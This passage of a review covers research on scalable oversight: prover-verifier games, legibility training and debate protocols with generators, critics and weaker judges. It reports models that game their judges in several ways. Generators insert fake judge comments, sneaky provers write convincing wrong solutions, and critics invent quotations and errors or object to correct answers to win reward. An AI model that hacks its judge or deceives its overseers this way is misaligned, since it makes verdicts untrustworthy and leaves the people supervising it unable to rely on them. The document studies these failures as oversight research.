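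The loss per attack doesn't help either, because it is 0.75 at both sites. The loss per successful attack does differ, at 3 for one site and 1 for the other. The same problem could arise with a red-team attacker near equilibrium with its defender. Its rarest attacks might target the most serious flaw, so a developer should consider how much harm each kind of attack does when it succeeds, as well as how often the attacker tries it.

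### How much shared interest a message needs

Most informants share some interests with their listeners. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a number and a listener who acts on the sender's report. It shows that, under standard assumptions, a biased sender in effect reports only a range in which the number lies.

In Wolitzky's version, the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants an estimate that matches the truth, and the sender wants the estimate to be higher than the truth by a fixed bias. With a bias of 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the listener's estimates are 0.15 and 0.65. A sender whose number is 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4. Both estimates miss that by 0.25, so this sender has no preference between the messages, and senders with any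 other number prefer the true one. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling.

Learning agents show a similar pattern. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), agents bargained over how to divide goods and could send each other strings of arbitrary symbols. Selfish agents failed to negotiate through these messages, while agents that also valued the other's reward learned to use them. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) reports that ordinary learning algorithms can produce communication between agents whose interests partly conflict, and that the agents communicate more when their interests overlap more.

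A message that looks informative may still be useless. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found agents whose messages predicted the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent.

If a sender wants the listener to say yes whatever the truth, then every cheap-talk equilibrium is uninformative, because the sender would always send whichever message made a yes most likely. A model rewarded for getting its answers accepted is in this position.

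A sender whose interests oppose the listener's can be useful only if the listener can check something. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economics paper, contrasts cheap talk, in which a sender can lie without penalty, with verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie. A mathematical proof is closer to verifiable disclosure, because a reader who can follow it doesn't need to trust its author.

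### Completeness and soundness

Prover-verifier games are meant to make a model's messages checkable in this way. In the version that Anil and colleagues introduced, the prover sends one message about a yes-or-no problem, and the verifier then tries to give the right answer. The prover is rewarded only when the verifier answers yes.

In one experiment, each 10-by-10 image contains a small plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier has to identify the colour but can look at only part of the image, while the prover always argues for the same colour, say blue. After training, the prover sends the position of the plus when it is blue, and the verifier looks there and accepts the claim. When the plus is red, the prover sends the position of the patch that looks most like a blue plus, and the verifier looks there and rejects the claim.

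The game has succeeded if the verifier's rule has two properties:

- The rule is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier when the right answer is yes.
- The rule is sound if no prover can ever convince the verifier when the right answer is no.

A verifier that always rejects is sound, and one that always accepts is complete, but neither has both properties. Soundness must hold against every possible prover, including those the verifier has not encountered.

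### Eight orders of play and three failures

Anil and colleagues considered the eight possible orders in which each player chooses its strategy and the problem and its right answer appear. For a neural network, choosing a strategy means fixing its weights.

| Order of play | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Nothing |
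| Both players together, then problem | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | The prover sends only noise |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | The verifier answers without the prover |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | The verifier answers without the prover |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | The verifier answers without the prover |
| Problem, then both players together | No | The verifier answers without the prover |

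When the verifier chooses its strategy after the problem has appeared, it answers without the prover. If the right answer is yes, it can choose the strategy "always say yes" and be correct without learning to check anything.

The prover sends no useful information when it must commit to a strategy first and the verifier can adapt to it. Anil and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which yes and no are equally likely and the verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover's loss is −log₂ of the probability that the verifier gives to yes. The prover can send "1" for yes and "0" for no, or it can send "2" every time. If it sends the honest messages, the verifier is always right, so the prover's loss is zero when the answer is yes and infinite when it is no. If it always sends "2", the verifier gives yes a probability of 1/2 and the prover's loss is always 1, so the prover chooses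 this strategy.

Half the answers are yes, so the verifier's probabilities for yes average 1/2 over all problems, however informative the prover's messages are. Because the loss is logarithmic, a probability below 1/2 raises the prover's loss more than one equally far above 1/2 lowers it. The prover's average loss is therefore smallest when its messages are uninformative and the verifier always gives a probability of 1/2.

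The third failure is an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover. It can happen when both players choose their strategies at the same time. A working protocol would help the verifier on all problems and the prover on those whose answer is yes, but neither player can establish one just by changing its own strategy.

Training can avoid this trap. For a version of the toy problem, Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches the honest protocol when the two players learn together, if every message initially has some chance of being sent. Their proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover. When the prover leads instead, gradient descent drives it to send only noise. In practice, they first trained the prover to solve the problems, so that its early messages had some connection with the truth and the verifier was less likely to ignore them.

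### Why it helps if the verifier commits first

The prover-verifier game is not zero-sum, so the minimax theorem does not apply and the order of moves can matter.

Suppose the verifier can compute a complete and sound rule. If it commits to this rule, the prover's best reply is to send a valid proof whenever the answer is yes. When the answer is no, nothing the prover sends will make the verifier accept. So the verifier is always right, and its loss is zero.

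If the verifier commits to a rule that isn't complete, no message will convince it on some problem whose answer is yes. If the rule isn't sound, some message will convince it on a problem whose answer is no, and the prover's best reply is to send that message. In both cases the verifier's loss is above zero, so it does better with the complete and sound rule. A verifier that moves first must plan for the best prover, while one that moves second needs to handle only the prover it faces.

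Commitment isn't enough if the verifier has nothing to check. If the prover in the toy problem could send "1" when the answer was no, it would always do so, and the verifier could not find a useful rule. Anil and colleagues assume the prover cannot do this. In the image game, the verifier can look at the patch and check for itself.

Finding the equilibrium in which the verifier moves first takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues trained the two networks in turn and then tested the result. High training accuracy wasn't good evidence, because the verifier might have learned to detect some accidental feature of misleading messages. The researchers therefore froze the verifier, kept training the prover against it, and also searched directly for messages that would make it answer yes. On the image task, the verifier's yes answers to the retrained prover were all correct, and it was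 right 99 percent of the time against the optimized messages. A verifier trained with a prover that was always rewarded for the right answer wrongly answered yes on every problem whose correct answer was no.

These are small problems, and the image results come from the best of four training runs, taken at the point where the verifier did best against optimized messages. The tests also can't rule out false proofs that are hard to find.

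The theorem assumes that the prover always sends the same message for the same problem and that the verifier mixes a fixed set of yes-or-no rules. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) proved that equilibria no longer match sound protocols when these restrictions are relaxed. They restored the match by letting the verifier ask the prover questions and by scoring the verifier on its worst case. A verifier scored on its average loses little by accepting a false proof that rarely comes up.

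They also trained GPT-4o to help the smaller GPT-4o mini decide whether Python programs met their specifications. In the two protocols that let the verifier ask questions, it was about 11 percent more accurate than a verifier trained alone. But a change in the training method then greatly improved the lone verifier's accuracy and had little effect on average accuracy with a prover. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from a poorly trained baseline. The same change improved worst-case performance with every protocol.

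### Solutions that people can check

OpenAI researchers were the first to train language models in a game of this kind. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. They began by training a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate.

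The researchers then trained a prover and a much smaller verifier in rounds. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the original prover and from all earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning to write solutions that get a high score. In its "helpful" role it earns a reward when the solution is also correct, and in its "sneaky" role when the solution is incorrect.

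One model, given different prompts, plays both a helpful role that cooperates with the verifier and a sneaky role that opposes it. In the helpful role, the reward for correctness comes from a list of known answers, so the game affects how solutions are written but not which ones count as correct. Kirchner and colleagues call a solution checkable if the verifier accepts it when it is correct and no sneaky prover of the same kind can get an incorrect solution accepted.

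The sneaky prover needed more training with each round to find convincing errors. The helpful prover became more accurate, and its solutions became easier for people to check. In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgments under the same 45-second limit, and they judged solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as those the model wrote before training, and far more of them were correct.

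In this experiment, people benefited from training aimed at a verifier with only about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. However, the same training made the sneaky solutions harder for people to catch. The evidence for this second effect is weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. If the finding is right, training makes good solutions clearer and bad ones more deceptive, and a reader who doesn't know which role wrote a solution is exposed to both effects.

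The method also depends on how much smaller the verifier is than the prover. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small model can't do the checking, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model its own size.

Under one alternative reward, the helpful and sneaky solutions developed such different styles that a very small classifier could tell them apart. The verifier could then do well by recognising the style instead of checking the mathematics. In TraceForge, a small critic of generated reasoning learned similar shortcuts.

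### Separating the solving from the explaining

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at about 60 and 80 percent, respectively.

As a remedy, Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem and training a second to turn its working into something people can check, because training a model's own reasoning to look convincing might teach it to hide its intentions. Kim and Lee tried this approach. They trained a solver only for correctness and then froze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solution, and in its faithful role it must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a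 wrong one. A verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for the solver and the translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for the verifier. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school mathematics problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
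| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. The comparison with the ordinary game probably exaggerates the benefit, because the ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of the prover's low score. The translations generally became shorter and better organised, which is encouraging, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people find them easier to check.

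The split also changes what an overseer can learn from the verifier's verdict. In Kirchner and colleagues' ideal equilibrium, the helpful prover is always right, so the verifier accepts everything it writes. Kim and Lee's solver is wrong on 43 percent of problems, and the translator has to keep those wrong answers. A complete and sound verifier would accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones, so its verdicts would still be informative. After two rounds, the sneaky translator could still fool Kim and Lee's verifier, though this took more training in the second round than in the first.

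A translation also doesn't record how the solver reached its answer, so an overseer who follows the steps can conclude that the answer is right but not that the solver used those steps.

### When only human judgment can settle the answer

All these experiments used problems with known answers. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers tasks in which correctness depends on human judgment, such as writing a long legal contract. Having an expert check every passage would be too expensive, so the paper examines whether a single untrusted prover can convince a verifier that consults the expert only a few times.

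An earlier result shows that a verifier cannot always rely on checking only some of the judgments. If the final answer depends on every judgment being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi prove that checking some of them is enough for robust tasks, meaning those whose final answer stays the same when a small share of the judgments change, and for judgments with a certain algebraic structure.

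Robustness helps because the prover can't change the answer with a few lies. If the answer stays the same even if up to 1 percent of the judgments are wrong, the prover has to falsify more than 1 percent to change it. A verifier that checks 300 judgments at random will then catch at least one false judgment about 95 percent of the time, whether the task involved ten thousand judgments or ten million. Much of the construction prevents the prover from changing the questions, or its record of the answers, once checking has begun.

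Asking several people the same question and taking the majority view can make many tasks more robust, but others are fragile by nature. If one bad clause would ruin a contract of 1,000 clauses, an expert who reads 300 of them at random has only a 30 percent chance of finding it.

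## Debate training with a generator, a critic and a weaker judge

An expert who checks random clauses of a long contract will probably miss a single bad one. Suppose a critic model knows the contract as well as its author does and earns a reward if the expert agrees that a clause is bad. The critic does best by pointing to the bad clause, so the expert has to read only that clause. If the contract has no bad clause, any clause the critic picks will pass the expert's check.

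In debate training, two models play a zero-sum game against each other, and a judge who is not a player decides which of them wins. An informant playing against its listener has no reason to reveal anything useful, but a debater is playing against the other debater, so showing the judge the truth can be the best way to win. A debater can sometimes also win by fooling the judge, which earns the same reward.

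### The theoretical case for debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise work too complex for people to check. The debaters break a disputed claim into smaller claims, pick one to dispute, and repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can settle directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model writing a large change to a program and a second model reviewing it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, a call to a library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the installed version differs from the documented one. The judge now has to check only which version is installed.

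Irving and his co-authors also proved that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If the same judge reads one written proof instead, it can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. In certain board games, for example, a written proof that the first player can force a win may need a reply to every possible line of play, which is far too much to read. Two expert debaters can play the game instead, and the judge checks who won.

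This result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Debate has a serious weakness when computing power is limited. Beth Barnes described it in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. In the standard example, the question is whether a very large number *N* is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater says that *N* is prime, divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of *N* into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor.

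One of these ten claims must be false, and both debaters know it, because fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such a number, so the honest debater can't tell which claim to dispute. If it guesses, it has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the right range, and the dishonest debater then divides that range into ten more. After five rounds, the honest debater has picked the right range every time in only one debate in 100,000. It loses the others even though it gave the right answer, so training would reward the dishonest debater.

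According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, arguments like this arose naturally in earlier experiments. An earlier protocol by some of the same researchers avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. This gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the judge looks at only a small part of the argument.

### Betting on where the error is

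Prover-estimator debate, the newer protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, changes what the honest side has to do. One debater, the prover, answers the question and defends the answer. The other, the estimator, never has to find a flaw and only has to state how likely each claim is to be true. Each round has four steps:

1. The prover divides the current claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
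3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim for the next round.

The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error if it is right about the error's direction, and loses the same amount if it is wrong. The estimator receives the opposite reward. In the last round, the protocol measures the error against a human judgment. In earlier rounds, it compares the estimator's previous probability for the claim with the probability that the estimator's new estimates imply. The prover also earns a reward at the start if the estimator's opening estimate agrees with the prover's answer.

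In the prime-number example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This implies that *N* is certainly not prime, which matches the estimator's opening estimate. Each subclaim then has a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, for an average of zero. To profit, it would have to know which of its subclaims was false.

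Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a prover that answers honestly receives an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1) against any estimator, where *d* is the depth of the debate and *ρ* measures how fragile the argument is. They also prove that for any prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average reward to about 1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1) times the share of questions it answers correctly. So if the prover commits to its strategy first and the estimator then responds as well as it can, the prover's best strategy is to answer almost every question correctly.

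The most important of the assumptions behind the guarantees is stability. If each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the main claim must change with probability at most *ρε*. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, and the claim is that most of them do. The claim becomes false only if at least a quarter of the supporting studies are overturned, so *ρ* is 4. A proof with ten steps that must all be correct has a *ρ* of 10. The protocol rejects a correct answer if the only arguments for it are fragile, which is safe but unhelpful. Robust tasks, for which a verifier can rely on a few random checks, have a similar property.

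The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim it puts forward, and the human judgment in the last round must be correct. The estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the method suits only arguments that divide into a few parts at a time. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error. The theorem also describes behavior at equilibrium, which training may not reach.

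Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with this protocol. Their debaters were copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that argued about the answers to questions on long stories. A stronger model checked the final subclaims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match those checks, and after every fifth round of estimator training they trained the prover by reinforcement learning. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60 percent with no upward trend, and the prover's average reward remained mostly negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear learning either.

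In their abstract, Guan and Hou describe this as a collapse into uninformative equilibria or into strategies that exploit the estimator. But the prover had probably not reached any equilibrium, because its behaviour hardly changed from that of the untrained model. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator answered close to 50 percent every time. The experiment shows that small models can fail to learn the protocol at all, but it did not test whether the protocol resists obfuscated arguments.

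### Google DeepMind's training experiment

The strongest evidence that debate can improve a model comes from a simpler protocol. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems similar to those in a hard American school competition. The same model, given different instructions for each role, writes a solution as the generator and comments on that solution as the critic. It reasons privately before writing in both roles. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judges whether the generator's final answer is correct.

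The judge never changes during training. It gives eight independent verdicts on each debate. The generator's reward *r* is the fraction of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so if six verdicts favour the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the test problems alone. The generator started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

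For comparison, the team trained the same model without a critic. Its reward kept rising while the accuracy of its answers peaked and then fell. It had learned judge hacking, which means winning the verdict by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right. For example, it inserted fake judge comments into its solutions. About 90 percent of solutions contained such comments by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

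With a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the true answers about as well late in training as early on. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on problems outside the training set.

| What determined the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who saw only the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge who saw the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

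Debate recovered about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers. That share is uncertain because the model trained on correct answers was run only once. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their statistical test overstates certainty, since it treats several answers to the same question as independent.

The researchers consider the 2-point gain less important than what happened to accuracy after the peak. Without a critic, accuracy declined as training went on, so a developer would need to stop at the right moment, which nobody could identify in a task with no known answers. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. Debate took longer to reach it, partly because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and partly because only half of each training batch improved the solutions.

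The team used cross-play to check whether the players were cycling. Later generators won more often against a fixed critic until training was about 40 percent complete, and later critics did better against a fixed generator until about 25 percent. After those points, neither side improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear sign of cycling. But they compared only checkpoints no more than 5 percent of training apart, so the test could miss a longer cycle like the one in the disc game.

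Two other methods for reducing judge hacking did worse than using the plain judge. When the judge compared pairs of solutions, the generator learned to exploit it faster. The generator's accuracy peaked lower and fell more quickly when it had to number its steps.

### Critics that never concede

The critic's statements became less trustworthy during the same training. The standard instructions told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions, and at first it often did. By late in training it rarely conceded, because the reward favoured objecting. If a solution is correct and the critic admits it, all eight verdicts will probably favour the generator, and the critic gets no reward. If it complains that the wording of the problem is ambiguous and sways one of the eight verdicts, it gets a reward of 0.125. Critics instructed to argue against the solution ended up behaving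 the same way.

The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. A generator that loses whether it is right or wrong learns nothing from its losses. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over, restored the balance. At 150 words, the critic turned to bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated again, though the generator's accuracy held up. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will learn to hack the judge by default unless the developers restrict it. But a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

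In another experiment, the team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff. It made up quotations from the solution and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the generator reply brought its accuracy close to the level it had reached with one critique and the stronger judge, but the replies also relied on capital letters and accusations. With the stronger judge, a reply did not help in early tests.

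The researchers also instructed the critic to mislead the weakened judge. After training, the critic still invented arithmetic errors that the judge accepted. The judge's verdicts were less accurate than with an ordinary critic, but the generator's answers improved about as much.

A debate may therefore satisfy a developer who plans to deploy only the generator, even if an overseer should not trust its verdicts. A concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues contrast with their own, shows this more clearly. Other researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as both generator and critic on an easier set of competition problems, with an 8-billion-parameter judge. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. When the critic had the last word, it learned to agree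 with the solution at first and then attack it in its final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

The generator can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 100 answers are right, and that after the critic's attacks the judge accepts only 10 percent of right answers and 2 percent of wrong ones. A right answer is still five times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training that rewards acceptance pushes the generator towards right answers. But the judge rejects about 92 of the 100 answers, and 72 of those are right. A rejected answer is therefore 79 percent likely to be right, compared with 80 percent before the debate, so an overseer learns almost nothing from a rejection.

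A critic that objects to every answer gives the overseer no more information than one that never objects. An objection is evidence of an error only if the critic objects more often to wrong answers than to correct ones.

Differences between the two experiments may explain why the judge stayed reliable in only one of them. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could solve most of its problems before training began, and that its developers shortened its reasoning to leave room for improvement. When the generator is nearly perfect, the critic has few real errors to find, so it can win often only by attacking correct answers. The Gemini generator was still wrong on about a quarter of its problems, which gave an honest critic more chances to win. The Gemini critic also had a strict word limit and a more capable judge. The Qwen results come from one run per protocol, so they show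 that debate can fail this way but not how often it will.

### Does the critic have to learn?

An experiment by the research group Arcadia Alignment suggests that training the critic may be unnecessary. In 2026 the group simulated training by sampling, without changing any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a judge model scored every pairing of a solution with one of its critiques. The researchers imitated a more strongly trained generator by drawing *n* solutions at random and keeping the one with the highest score. With *n* = 10, the best-scoring of the 50 solutions has a 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or about 18 percent, chance of being selected, compared with 2 percent for a single draw. They imitated a trained critic by keeping the critiques that lowered the judge's score the most.

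On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered the author's accuracy, a form of judge hacking that occurred without any training. Adding a critic largely removed the problem on both programming problems and Lean proofs, but selecting the most damaging critiques made no significant difference to the author's accuracy on any of the three kinds of task. Letting the author reply helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on proofs.

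This appears to conflict with the DeepMind study, in which frozen critics did no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main experiment, and its estimates became noisier as it selected critiques more strongly, so it could have missed a small benefit. Its method also picks the best solution to each question separately, so the author can't learn a trick that works on every question. In the DeepMind study, the author did learn such tricks, including impersonating the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skill depends more on the question. If so, a critic that keeps learning would help mainly in longer training, which sampling can't imitate.

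DeepMind also tested how well the critic could learn with access to the correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too noisy or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

### What a judge gains from hearing both sides

Earlier work focused on the judge's accuracy, which matters to an overseer who wants to rely on individual verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first to show that training debaters could raise it. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model argued for different answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

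Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. In a comparison called consultancy, a model argued for an assigned answer with no opponent, and training it did not make the judge more accurate. After training, the debaters quoted 96 percent more words from the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself.

Refutation contributed little to the gain. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge two one-sided arguments written independently, it was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for debate. One-round debates, in which the debaters could not respond to each other, worked as well as two-round ones. Much of the benefit probably came from the judge seeing evidence for both answers, which helps less when the judge can already see everything the debaters see.

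Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied that harder case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, without training any of the models. A judge saw a programming problem or visual puzzle, a stronger model's answer and, in some versions, the opinion of a critic, who was free to agree with the answer. They compared this with consultancy, in which the stronger model defended its answer alone. The table shows how much debate raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict, according to the researchers' review of sampled transcripts.

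| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

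Debate helped the first three pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. In the first three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's opinion as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues found this pattern in only five pairs, so it needs testing on others. The gain also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points.

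Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of right answers that the judge rejected stayed about the same. The critic's opening comment produced all of the improvement, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

These critics had not been trained to win. When they were wrong, they usually approved a bad answer and seldom invented an objection to a good one. The DeepMind and Qwen experiments showed that training on 1 − *r* pushes a critic toward inventing objections, so a developer can't assume that a critic that helps before debate training will still help afterward. Repeating Elasky and colleagues' tests on the trained critic would show whether it still separates right answers from wrong ones.

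*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results with human judges than many studies found with AI judges. The experiments involved 507 people and covered ten little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, one true and one false, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Here too, the debaters were not trained for the debates. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the arguments. The table gives the share of correct choices for the human judges and for several AI judges given no special instructions about what to believe.

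| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. People did not improve after consultancy, in which one model argued for one statement and answered questions. People had more to gain from debate than most of the AI judges, because many people started with a misconception, whereas the stronger AI judges already knew most of the answers. After the debate, people still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

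Debate sometimes strengthened false beliefs in AI judges. When Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to hold a false view of the general topic, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1 percent before the debate to 8.1 percent after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. A developer who uses one AI model to judge two others therefore needs to test that judge, since other models' results are a poor guide.

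Combining people's verdicts improved accuracy. When groups of human judges voted, with votes weighted by confidence, their accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Individuals' more confident verdicts were also more often correct. Among all the people who judged a debate on the same question before any group discussion, 61 percent chose correctly. Keeping only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised this to 75 percent, but only 28 percent of verdicts met that threshold.
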